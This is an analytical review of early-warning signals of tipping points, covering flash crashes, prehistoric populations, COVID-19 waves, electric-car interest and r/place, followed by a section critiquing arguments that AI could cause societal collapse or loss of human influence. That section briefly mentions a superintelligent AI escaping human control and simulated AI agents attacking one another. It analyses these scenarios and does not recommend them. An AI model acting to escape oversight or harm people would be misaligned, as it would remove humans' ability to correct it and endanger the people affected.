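Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement by a commissioner of the American futures regulator, describes a nervous market in which sellers were struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon. Then one institution used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion, and within minutes the disruption spread to other markets. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program set its pace at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and finished within 20 minutes. If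 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 4,500 in the next. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even if the extra volume came from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

A 20-minute sale gives only 20 one-minute observations, too few for even one reliable window. Prices taken every second would give 1,200, but an analyst would still need several minutes of data to see a trend, and someone would then have to act on it. The data can also arrive late. ForexLive (2010) reports that for more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., New York Stock Exchange quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds, or more.

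Warning that the market was fragile would have been easier than predicting the crash itself, because trading was volatile all day and buyers were already scarce. But many volatile days end without a crash. An automatic trading halt requires no forecast, since it is triggered after prices have begun to fall.

The two crypto cascades that followed sudden tariff news posed a similar problem for early warning. Prices moved within minutes of an unscheduled announcement, and the exchanges' automatic sales then drove them further. Garcia Seuma argues that when a shock arrives faster than the market can recover from ordinary disturbances, the earlier record contains no gradual approach to detect. Faster sampling would not help in that case, but counting the positions close to forced sale might still show how much damage a shock could do.

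## Past societies, human responses and an online crowd

Most societies change more slowly than markets, which leaves more time to act on a warning. But their records are usually much poorer. Archaeologists have looked for early-warning signals in the remains of prehistoric communities, and other researchers have tested them on recent epidemics and on the adoption of a new technology.

### Neolithic populations in radiocarbon dates

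After farming reached Europe, many regional populations grew quickly and then collapsed. Sean Downey, Randall Haas and Stephen Shennan looked for early-warning signals of these collapses in nine regions between about 8,000 and 4,000 years ago. *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016) reports that autocorrelation and variance both rose before the collapse in seven of the nine.

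Nobody counted these populations, so the researchers estimated them from radiocarbon dates. Dating a piece of charcoal or bone gives a probability for each calendar year within a range. For each year, the researchers added up the probabilities from all dated samples in a region and treated a high total as a sign of a large population. This assumes that more people leave more remains. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* supports the assumption, because the totals correlated with the share of young people in cemeteries, a separate sign of population growth.

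Uncertain dates blur such a record. If the uncertainty spread each sample evenly over five time steps, random counts would have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8, rising to 0.9 if it spread them over ten. A gradual loss of precision from five steps to ten could therefore look like slowing, but it would also halve the variance, and Downey and colleagues found that variance rose. Errors in converting radiocarbon ages to calendar years can also create artificial peaks and troughs, according to EARTH Magazine's *From boom to bust in Neolithic Europe*. Downey and colleagues simulated such errors, along with uneven sampling and the decay of older remains, and concluded that they were unlikely to explain the signals.

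The news report's claim that the signals predicted the collapses very accurately is harder to judge. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* finds that most regions had a boom after the first farmers arrived and a decline within a few hundred years, so a forecaster who predicted decline everywhere would usually have been right. There are also few lasting booms in which the signals could have given a false alarm.

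The timing of the warnings was also vague. In the Paris Basin, warning signs appeared about 6,800 and 6,300 years ago, roughly 575 and 75 years before the population crashed about 6,225 years ago, according to IFLScience's *Warning signs detected for collapse of ancient populations*.

### Pueblo building activity

Tree rings give much more precise dates. An intact outer ring shows the exact year a tree was felled, and archaeologists have dated timbers from Pueblo settlements across what is now the south-western United States. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used the number of trees felled each year, over about eight centuries, as a measure of building activity. Building came in bursts, and after each one activity collapsed and people adopted new kinds of settlement, architecture and pottery.

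Scheffer and colleagues suggest that people gradually lost faith in the established way of life, while past investment and pressure to conform delayed any change. They illustrate this with the model

A(t) = tanh(P + c A(t − 1) + noise),

where A is the average attitude to change, from −1 if everyone is content to 1 if everyone wants change. P is how serious people think their problems are, c is the pressure to agree with others, and the function tanh keeps A between −1 and 1. If c is greater than 1, contentment and discontent can both be stable.

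With c = 1.5, the contented state disappears at a fold when P reaches about 0.21. About 39 per cent of a small disturbance in attitude remains after a year at P = 0, compared with 87 per cent at P = 0.2, where more than 80 per cent of people are still content. Unrest after a bad harvest would therefore last much longer near the tipping point, and a survey that only counted malcontents might not reveal the danger.

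Scheffer and colleagues could not survey the ancient Pueblos about their attitudes, so they studied building activity, which they assumed those attitudes affected. They removed the slow trend from each period of growing activity and computed the indicators in 60-year windows, or 20-year windows for short periods. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose in four of the five periods. The probability of such a set of rises in autocorrelation occurring by chance, estimated from randomised records, was 0.0038. Poor harvests alone do not explain the collapses, because every period also had marked falls in maize productivity that did not cause a collapse.

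However, the researchers picked the dates of the collapses by eye and analysed only the phases of growth before them, so they could not count false alarms. Growth itself could also have produced the signals. Suppose true building activity always has a standard deviation of 30 per cent of its average and an autocorrelation of 0.6, and archaeologists recover a random sample of the timbers. If they date an average of 10 trees per year, changes in building contribute 9 to the variance of the yearly count and random sampling contributes about 10. The sampling errors are independent from year to year, so they lower the measured autocorrelation to 0.28. With 100 trees per year, building contributes 900 and sampling about 100, and the measured autocorrelation is 0.54, so variance and autocorrelation both rise even though recovery has not slowed.

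The randomised records would not reveal this effect, because their statistical properties do not change over time. Its size depends on how many trees archaeologists recovered from each period. Until someone rules this effect out, the low probability is stronger evidence of a change in the fluctuations than of a loss of stability in Pueblo society. Separate evidence that violence increased towards the end of three periods does support the idea that the society was under strain.

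No clear signal preceded the last and most dramatic collapse, which began in the 1270s and ended with the emigration of the region's remaining farmers. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the collapse to a severe climatic downturn and other outside pressures. That is plausible, though they acknowledge that the last period was short and the data noisy. The explanation needs support from the climate record, because no result could count against a theory that treats a signal as evidence of internal fragility and a missing signal as evidence of an outside cause.

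Archaeologists may be able to tell how severe a change will be from some measures but not others. In *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016) compared two simultaneous transformations in the Southwest, only one of which, at Mesa Verde, was a critical transition. Variation in settlement size increased before both, but variation in social institutions increased only before the critical transition. Two cases are too few to establish whether variation in social institutions would distinguish critical transitions elsewhere.

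### The second wave of COVID-19

Epidemics provide daily data and a well-understood threshold. The control parameter is R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Below R = 1, an imported cluster of cases dies out, and above it the cluster can grow into a new wave. The threshold is a transcritical bifurcation, so case numbers should take longer to settle after a disturbance as R approaches 1.

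If people are infectious for an average of ten days, a cluster of cases shrinks at a rate of about (1 − R)/10 per day. The recovery time is then 20 days at R = 0.5 and 100 days at R = 0.9. Early-warning theory requires R to change much more slowly than the cluster shrinks, but in 2020 R often rose from its lowest point to above 1 within a few weeks.

*Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence* (Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this matters in ten places that had a second wave by mid-September 2020. In one group of six, R had generally risen slowly and the random fluctuations were mostly close to normally distributed. The other four fitted these assumptions less well. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing the weeks around the start of the second wave from earlier weeks. Each AUC is a range because the researchers removed the trend in two ways.

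| Indicator | Six places closer to the assumptions | Four other places |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.67–0.71 | 0.09–0.20 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.52–0.53 | 0.28–0.50 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.36–0.40 | 0.04–0.10 |
| Skewness | 0.47–0.55 | 0.29–0.46 |

Variance did moderately well in the first group. In the second group it tended to fall when it should have risen, possibly because the first wave was still fading. The longest warning was five days, in Luxembourg, which was running more than 70,000 tests a week for a population of about 600,000. Health officials could not have used the grouping at the time, because the researchers measured the rise in R from data that ran up to the start of the second wave.

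Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022) computed ten indicators for each of 27 European countries in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*. Theory predicted that nine of the ten would rise, but only 22 of the 270 trends were significant rises, while 61 were significant falls. The test was generous because each record continued past R = 1 to the next peak in R.

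Simulations by Dablander and colleagues explain the falls. When they held R at 0.5 for 200 days after a first wave and then raised it slowly, variance and autocorrelation rose before the second wave. When they held it there for only 50 days, cases were still falling from the first wave, and both indicators fell with them at first, whether or not a second wave followed.

The two studies' results differ even for Luxembourg, where Proverbio and colleagues saw variance rise but Dablander and colleagues found four indicators falling significantly and only one rising. Proverbio's team analysed the number of people currently infected, while Dablander's used daily reported cases over a different period. O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, found that combined indicators could predict some increases in cases across 24 countries, but their reliability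 changed from wave to wave, so success in one wave does not reliably predict success in the next.

The most encouraging result concerns the end of a wave. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025), in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, examined 315 local areas of England before the peak in cases around Christmas 2020. They counted a warning when the variance stayed unusually high for three days in a row, which happened before the peak in 271 areas (86 per cent).

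That figure is weak evidence that the variance can forecast a peak. Cases were climbing, and larger numbers usually fluctuate more, so the variance would probably have risen whether the peak was one week away or six. Every wave peaks eventually, so the useful information would be the date of the peak, and the areas' first warnings were spread over 74 days. The areas were also all part of one national epidemic, so they are far from 315 independent tests.

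### Interest in electric cars

Researchers have also looked for slowing before a change that many people want. In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) used daily data from 2018 to July 2023 to study the share of advert views on Auto Trader, a British car-selling website, that went to electric cars. They treated the dominance of petrol and diesel cars as the current equilibrium and asked whether it was losing stability.

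Five events caused sudden spikes in interest: two government announcements about banning new petrol cars, a fuel shortage and two jumps in fuel prices. The researchers measured how long interest took to fall three quarters of the way back to its earlier level. This return time was more than six times as long after the fifth spike, in June 2022, as after the second, in November 2020. Autocorrelation and variance also rose over the whole period.

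The return times are useful because they measure recovery directly, but the shocks differed. An announcement is news for a few days, whereas high fuel prices can last for weeks. Interest may have lasted longer after the later spikes because their causes lasted longer, and five events are too few to distinguish this explanation from slower recovery.

The rise in autocorrelation is also less certain than its reported probability of 0.016 suggests. Lennart Baumgärtner, a referee, told Boulton and colleagues that a single spike affects every two-year window that includes it, and that their significance test discarded the autocorrelation in the data. The test compared the trend with randomly shuffled values, as Wen and colleagues did in their currency study. Boulton and colleagues replied that the trends persisted with shorter windows and added a warning that the spikes violated the assumption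 of white noise.

Gianluca Grimalda, a second referee, questioned whether the market had two equilibria, since supply and demand could balance at any share of electric cars. Grimalda thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to use the slowing to predict a switch. Boulton and colleagues cite Norway, where electric cars have taken over the market, and feedbacks such as batteries getting cheaper as factories make more of them.

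They also suggested that some cheaper price bands might already have passed a tipping point around December 2022. In August 2025, Finance Connect's *Used EV market nears “tipping point,” say 93% of dealers* (2025) described the market as still approaching one. A dealer survey is weak evidence, but the disagreement shows how hard it is to check such a forecast when nobody has defined the transition in advance.

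### People who respond to scarcity

The standard theory assumes that nothing in the system reacts to the danger, but people do. They avoid crowds when infections rise, which lowers R, and they may protect a forest when it becomes scarce.

Bauch and colleagues (2016), in *Early warning signals of regime shifts in coupled human–environment systems*, modelled the second case with social and ecological data from old-growth forests in Oregon. In their model, support for conservation grows when forest becomes scarce and weakens when the forest seems safe. They compared this model with one of the same forest that left out the human response.

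A simplified calculation shows how such a response can hide a warning. Suppose a forest recovers from small losses at rate k on its own, and people's efforts to protect it add g to that rate. With constant shocks, the variance is proportional to 1/(k + g). If rising demand for timber reduces k from 1 to 0.2 and nobody protects the forest, the variance grows fivefold. If g is 1, the same fall in k reduces the total rate only from 2 to 1.2, and the variance grows by 67 per cent.

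The response also moves the tipping point. With g = 1, the forest stays stable even when k has fallen to −0.2, where it would collapse without protection. The variance is then only two and a half times its original value. If public support suddenly disappears, the total recovery rate drops from 0.8 to −0.2 and the forest starts to collapse. Someone who monitored only the trees would have seen a modest rise in variance and no sign that public support was about to disappear.

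Bauch and colleagues found that the human response added new kinds of regime shift and could make the signals weaker. It could also make them ambiguous, because similar signals came before a shift to widespread conservation and before the collapse of both the forest and support for protecting it. In some cases people relaxed whenever the forest recovered and acted only when it was in immediate danger, which kept the forest close to the threshold indefinitely. Its recovery would always be slow, but an analyst looking for a rising trend might find none.

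Monitoring people as well as the environment may help to detect a coming regime shift. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* reports that in many coupled human–environment models, social data gave much better warning of regime shifts than environmental data did. In the calculation above, a survey of support for conservation might show that g was becoming fragile. But this advantage comes from models in which the researchers decided how people behave. *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models* (Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand, 2024) reviews many ways in which changes in human behaviour can tip such a system, for better or worse. An analyst would need to know which of them applied.

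### Warnings that change the outcome

People may act on a published warning, which adds another feedback. If they prevent the transition, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

Suppose 20 of 100 districts are heading for an outbreak. A signal appears in 16 of them and in 16 of the other 80, so half of its 32 warnings are correct. Officials act on every warning and prevent 12 of the 16 outbreaks. Only four of the 32 warnings are now followed by an outbreak, so the share that appear correct falls from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Eight outbreaks still occur, four with a warning and four without, so the apparent detection rate falls from 80 per cent to 50 per cent. Officials who judged the signal by these figures might abandon it, even though the figures fell because its warnings had helped them prevent outbreaks.

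A warning can also help cause the event it predicts. If depositors hear that a bank is fragile, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Boulton and colleagues hope this effect can be used for good, with governments and firms using early signs of a tipping point to decide when to push the electric car market past it. But if a company built more charging stations because of the signal and sales then rose sharply, the rise would not show that the market had been about to tip by itself.

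One way to test a warning despite these effects is to leave some comparable cases without intervention, as the researchers did when they stopped fertilising Peter Lake but continued in another lake. Withholding help from a district facing an epidemic would be much harder to justify. Another way is to use only records from before people responded. Proverbio and colleagues ended their COVID-19 data in mid-September 2020 because new restrictions were rapidly changing the course of the epidemic. This tests the theory more cleanly but leaves out the conditions in which a government would use the signal.

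### Thousands of transitions on a shared canvas

The online event r/place provided a large number of similar transitions, which the other human examples lack. The website Reddit let users change the colour of one pixel at a time on a shared canvas, usually with a five-minute wait between changes. Groups organised to draw flags, logos and other pictures, defend them, and sometimes replace those of others. In 2022, 10.4 million people made 160 million changes in three and a half days and created about 10,900 drawings.

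Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, treated each drawing as a separate system. They built a reference image from the colour each pixel had held longest over the previous three hours. The state variable was the share of pixels that differed from this image. They counted a transition when the share exceeded 35 per cent and was at least six times its average over those three hours. Some of the sudden changes this definition captures were not lasting regime shifts, because the old picture later returned.

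The researchers then built a detector in four steps.

1. Every five minutes, they calculated 19 changing quantities for each drawing, including its variance, the number of active users and the share of attacked pixels that defenders had restored. They kept a seven-hour history of each and added five simpler facts, such as the drawing's age.
2. They used this information to train decision trees, which predict a result through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones.
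3. The trees learned to predict the time until the next transition from 1.53 million moments in the 2022 event.
4. The researchers tested the detector on drawings that they had kept out of the training data, and in a separate test they trained it on all of 2022 and applied it to 2023.

An early version of the detector used a shortcut, because a transition had to follow a fairly calm period and so calm itself could serve as a warning. The researchers therefore kept only moments that came after a calm period, whether or not a transition followed. This made the test fairer but narrower, since fewer than half of the drawings had any suitable moments.

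The final detector caught half of the transitions due within 20 minutes, with a false-positive rate of 3.7 per cent. Its AUC was 0.833 for warnings 20 minutes ahead and 0.694 for six hours ahead. It did far better than variance, the best of the standard indicators. Its performance fell only slightly on the 2023 event, although the canvas, the available colours and many of the players' plans differed.

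A false-positive rate of 3.7 per cent would still give someone defending a drawing about 53 minutes of false warnings a day. If 1 per cent of all moments fell within 20 minutes of a transition, about 12 per cent of warnings would be right. Performance also varied widely between transitions, and for 27 per cent of them the detector did no better than chance at 20 minutes. Some of the successes may have come from spotting an attack that had already begun, which is useful to defenders but is different from detecting a loss of stability beforehand.

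Falmagne and colleagues used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each piece of information contributed to the detector's predictions. Slower recovery was a strong sign that a transition was near. Faster recovery in the recent past was a weaker and usually earlier sign, and the same drawing could show both. Simple pictures, poorly coordinated users and a history of attacks also made the detector predict an earlier transition. SHAP cannot show that any of these patterns caused the transitions.

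A small mathematical model helps explain how recovery can slow down or speed up before a transition in the same kind of system. In the model, more defenders join in as damage grows, but they give up if the damage becomes too severe. When the researchers gradually weakened the defence, recovery slowed before the drawing was lost at a bifurcation. When they increased the rate of attack instead, recovery became faster before a rate-induced transition. An analyst who looked only for slowing would miss the second kind of transition, again partly because of how people respond.

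Falmagne and colleagues could do all this because they had thousands of drawings made under the same rules, with every change recorded. They could train their detector on real transitions, whereas other researchers have had to use simulated ones, and count false alarms among the many drawings that survived without a transition. They could also test it on new drawings and a new event. The drawings were not fully independent, because neighbours competed for space and one large group could attack several of them. However, the test on the second event makes it unlikely that the detector had merely been fitted to the peculiarities of the first.

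Some social changes happen often enough to offer a weaker form of replication. Thousands of firms fail, many towns lose a main employer, and diseases break out locally again and again. An analyst could train a detector on such cases if the records were comparable and included enough firms or towns that survived. But the first collapse of an occupation throughout a country, the breakdown of a particular state, or the arrival of a technology that affects every industry at once may have only a few precedents, under other institutions and with other data. Dividing the country into hundreds of districts would not solve this, because one national cause would affect them all and leave few unaffected districts for comparison.

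## Arguments and simulations about AI-driven shifts

Because there are so few precedents, researchers who expect AI to transform a society rely on arguments, equations and simulations. Several of these describe a slow build-up followed by a collapse or a permanent loss of human influence. This pattern resembles the approach to a critical transition, but early-warning signals could apply only if the AI-driven shift also has the conditions that make a system recover more slowly from disturbances.

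### Many small harms and a trigger

Most writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns a single event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh cites the 2009 review by Scheffer and colleagues for the idea that a small disturbance near a threshold can cause an abrupt change.

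A thought experiment set in 2040 illustrates the hypothesis. In it, fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together.

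In the marble analogy, the accumulated harms flatten the bowl and the cyberattack is the jolt. If the analogy holds, society should recover more slowly from small shocks as the collapse approaches. But resilience can also mean the size of the shock a system can absorb, which may shrink without any slowing in recovery. For example, if power companies, banks and hospitals all come to depend on the same software, each may still repair small faults as quickly as before, but one large fault can disable them all.

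The trigger in the thought experiment also illustrates the hypothesis poorly. The hypothesis is that a modest disturbance would be enough once society is fragile, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents might be disastrous for a resilient society too. An ordinary power cut, of a kind the same society had previously overcome, would be a better example.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms by arguing that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, including a search for early-warning signals. However, the paper does not estimate any thresholds and leaves open how to identify such signals. Testing them would also be difficult. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that harm from everyday AI use can build up without any single event that clearly breaches a safety requirement. An analyst would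 then have no transition date against which to check a warning.

### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that if AI replaces human work, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if every AI system does what its owner wants. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need employees and customers.

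Their main historical example is the rentier state, a country whose government relies on oil or similar revenue. Because it depends less on taxing its citizens, it can be less responsive to them. This evidence is relevant, but it does not show that governments always become less responsive when they depend less on their citizens. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

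Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that profit from AI can spend those profits on lobbying for rules that favour AI. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they become dependent on a government that no longer needs them. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which speeds up their replacement.

These are reinforcing feedbacks, but a reinforcing feedback does not by itself create a tipping point. Let L be the amount of influence that people have lost, and suppose

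dL/dt = a − L + gL.

Here a is the direct pressure from AI, −L is society's tendency to restore lost influence, and g is the strength of the feedback. If g is below 1, the loss settles at a/(1 − g) and the recovery rate is 1 − g. With a = 0.1, raising g from 0 to 0.8 increases the loss from 0.1 to 0.5 and cuts the recovery rate from 1 to 0.2, but there is still only one equilibrium and no jump. An abrupt shift to a second stable state would require the feedback to outweigh the restoring tendency over some range of L and then weaken again. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that g is positive, but none to think that the feedback is that strong.

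Some versions of the scenario have no feedback. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents it as a chain in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. This chain could end very badly, but the outcome would track the pressure from AI, so it gives no reason to expect a threshold.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe the loss of influence as effectively irreversible. They argue mainly that people would be unable to shrink AI's role, because strikes would no longer hurt employers and AI-assisted police could prevent protests. This is not hysteresis, since people might regain their influence if AI's role did shrink to its earlier level.

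### Resistance and conflict

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička criticises both papers for including only feedbacks that make matters worse and for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who destroyed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Countries also differ in their laws, welfare systems and politics, so AI is unlikely to affect them all in the same way or at the same speed.

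Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology exists, much as a rumour can cause a bank run. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", and also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest broke out, seemingly without warning.

Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues appear to have published a reply, but their papers answer part of the criticism. Kasirzadeh describes corrective feedbacks that eventually fail to contain the damage, and the thought experiment includes riots. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, though they expect AI-assisted security forces to suppress them. The disagreement is therefore about how strong the opposition would be, which neither side measures. Jedlička's examples do not settle this, since the Luddites had little lasting direct effect.

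Opposition to AI could make early-warning signals harder to interpret. In the equation above, opposition that grows with the loss would speed up recovery and hide part of the slowing, as conservation efforts do in the Oregon forest model. Opposition might also have its own tipping point, if people join a protest only when enough others have. A sudden ban on AI would then be a regime shift too, and an analyst who saw recovery slow down could not tell whether a ban or the AI-driven shift was coming.

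If some countries adopt AI much later than others, they could serve as rough controls, like Paul Lake, the reference lake in the Michigan experiment. They would be poor controls in a global crisis, though, because trade and finance would connect them to the early adopters.

### Models with a threshold

Two mathematical models make the required conditions more explicit, but both concern the loss of human skills, a narrower subject than the fate of institutions. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) shares their underlying idea and argues that people will hand over decisions to AI until deciding for themselves seems illogical.

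Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use the equations

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D).

H is people's capability and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. The control parameter K is AI's capability relative to human experts. People gain skill at a rate set by α when they practise and lose it at a rate set by β when they delegate. They delegate more when AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ). The small constant ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning again.

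While K is below 1, the model has two stable states. In one, people keep all their skills and delegate nothing, and in the other they delegate everything and have no skills left. Near the first state, a small rise in delegation decays at the rate γ(1 − K), which falls to zero as K approaches 1, so the model predicts critical slowing down.

In simulations with random variation between people, however, the shift came earlier. Average capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues compare this to noise-induced tipping. By their formula, the recovery rate at K = 0.85 is still 30 per cent of its value at K = 0.5, so an observer would have seen recovery take about three times as long, rather than grow without limit.

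The evidence for this model's assumptions is stronger than the evidence for its threshold. Students who used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17 per cent lower than others on an exam taken without it. Specialists who had used AI for 12 weeks to help find bowel growths found 21 per cent fewer when they worked without it. Park and colleagues fitted β separately to each result, and they acknowledge that fitting one parameter to one number does not test the model. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but the technology in that case was the internet rather than AI, and a gradual decline in scores cannot show whether a collapse will follow.

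The model gives weaker support for near-irreversibility than the paper suggests. The paper puts the time to recover from zero skill at roughly 1/(αε), or 100/α. But if people lost access to AI and had to do every task themselves, D would be zero, and under the first equation they would go from no skill to half of full capability in about 4.6/α. Growth is very slow only at the start, because regained skill speeds up further learning. In this model, people stay dependent mostly because they keep delegating.

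*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models a person's capacity to adapt, z, which grows through exploration and decays without it. If s is the share of effort that goes into exploration, and AI assistance reduces s, the steady states above zero satisfy

z^(γ − 1)(1 − z) = ρ(1 − s)/(ηs),

where η and ρ set the speeds of growth and decay. In this equation γ measures how strongly new learning depends on existing capacity.

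Whether AI assistance leads to a sudden collapse or a steady decline depends on γ, which researchers would have to measure. With γ = 2 and the other constants set to 1, reducing exploration from 90 to 81 per cent lowers capacity from 0.87 to 0.62 and the recovery rate from 0.59 to 0.13, so the standard signals might work. At 80 per cent the system reaches a fold, and if exploration falls any further, capacity collapses to zero. With γ = 1, capacity instead declines smoothly and reaches zero only when exploration is down to 50 per cent.

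### Which conditions hold

Detecting critical slowing down requires a measurable variable, and most of the arguments are vague about what that variable would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents effective human agency as a number between 0 and 1 but calls this conceptual shorthand. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more concrete measures, such as AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions made by AI, and the complexity of legislation. Their questions for research include where any tipping points in these measures lie.

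Such figures could reveal a decline in human influence, but estimating a recovery rate from them would be hard. A yearly statistic provides only 20 observations in two decades, and a strong trend would dominate most of these series. Some familiar measures could also be misleading. In an illustration that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economic simulations, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. *Predictive Assistance* makes a similar point about skills, that a person can finish tasks faster with AI while becoming less able to handle unfamiliar ones.

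The table compares the three most developed accounts with what the theory requires.

| Condition | Kasirzadeh | Kulveit and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable state variable | Not specified | Several proposed, none tested | Skill, measured by test scores |
| Two stable states | Assumed | Suggested by the claim of irreversibility | Follow from the equations |
| Reinforcing feedback | Argued for | Argued for in detail | Built into the equations |
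| Control parameter slower than recovery | Not shown; the scenario has rapid automation | Not shown; competition is expected to speed up adoption | Not shown; their own data suggest the opposite |

The last row shows the most serious problem. Park and colleagues estimate K from AI scores on four professional and academic tests, relative to human scores. It was 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, both dated March 2023, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By this measure, AI passed their threshold of about 0.85 almost at once. Human skills change much more slowly. With their fitted values of β, full delegation would take about 50 weeks to reduce the bowel specialists' skill to 37 per cent of its starting level, and about 42 years to reduce airline pilots' situational awareness by the same proportion. K, the control parameter, would have crossed the threshold long before capability had time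 to settle, so there would be no slow approach during which to look for warnings.

Test scores may exaggerate the speed of change, because a model that passes a medical exam does not immediately take over a hospital's work. A better control parameter might be the share of work that people hand to AI. People disagree about how quickly that share will grow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the argument that advanced AI could solve its own deployment problems and spread much faster than earlier technologies. But regulation and organised opposition could slow adoption, and electricity took decades to measurably raise productivity. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) notes that few studies model AI's spread quantitatively.

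Even a slow rollout of AI might be too fast for the theory to apply. If a labour market or school system takes ten years to recover from a disturbance, a 30-year transition is only three times as long as the recovery.

### When change outpaces adaptation

A fast AI rollout fits rate-induced tipping better than a slow approach to a fold. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found that five speakers on the pessimistic side argued that AI would disrupt jobs and skills faster than institutions could adapt. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about regulation and about culture, where people need time to learn to resist new forms of manipulation.

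Workers can fall behind without crossing a tipping point, however. Suppose employers' needs shift steadily, and each year workers close a tenth of the gap between those needs and their skills. If needs shift by 2 points a year, the gap settles at 20 points, and if they shift by 5, it settles at 50. Workers are worse off in the second case, but they still catch up once needs stop shifting.

Rate-induced tipping requires adaptation to fail when the gap gets too wide. Suppose workers close a tenth of the gap each year but give up retraining once they are 40 points behind. Any shift that continues at more than 4 points a year will eventually leave them behind for good, although they could have managed the same total change at a slower pace. Their rate of recovery stays the same until they give up, so an analyst looking for slower recovery would see no warning.

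Pessimists usually leave out this second step. It is plausible, since colleges can close and people can despair of finding work, but someone would need to show that such a limit exists and roughly where it lies. If it exists, the size of the gap and the pace of change would be more useful to watch than autocorrelation.

### Autocorrelation in a community of AI agents

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) measured autocorrelation in a simulated society made up entirely of AI agents. The language model GPT-4o controlled the residents of a small community. Each resident had to consume about one unit of resources a day and started with enough for about a week. Residents chose which of three factories to work in and exchanged messages. They could also give resources away, create new residents, or attack others and take their resources.

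The researchers changed the residents' values through written instructions. For example, they told some residents to reject benevolence and act with indifference to the needs of others. In the stability experiments, each resident had a 50 per cent chance of receiving such an instruction, and communities started with 3 to 33 residents. The state variable was population size.

Zhang and colleagues looked for alternative states by calculating how much the population tended to grow or shrink at each size. They found a stable equilibrium at a high population and an unstable one below it, from which communities tended to either recover or collapse. The distance between the two is a measure of safety. They also calculated the lag-1 autocorrelation of deviations from the average population, using only runs that did not collapse.

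For steady recovery, a lag-1 autocorrelation of r implies a recovery time of −1/ln(r) steps. Near a fold, the recovery rate is proportional to the distance between the two equilibria, so the distances give a second estimate. The last column of the table gives this second estimate, scaled to match the baseline.

| Condition | Autocorrelation | Recovery time from autocorrelation | Distance between equilibria | Recovery time predicted from distance |
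|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.985 | 66 steps | 19.0 | 66 steps |
| Without benevolence | 0.993 | 142 steps | 5.4 | 233 steps |
| Without power | 0.989 | 90 steps | 11.2 | 112 steps |
| Without tradition | 0.958 | 23 steps | 21.4 | 59 steps |

The two measures rank the four conditions in the same order, which is encouraging, but they are not independent because they come from overlapping sets of runs. The sizes of the changes also do not match well. Without tradition, the distance grew by only 13 per cent, while the implied recovery time fell by about two thirds.

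The recovery times are also hard to take literally. Runs across the whole study lasted 45.9 steps on average, so three of the four estimates are longer than the average run. Without tradition, the autocorrelation turned negative after 8 to 10 steps, whereas steady recovery at the estimated rate would have left it at about 0.68 after nine.

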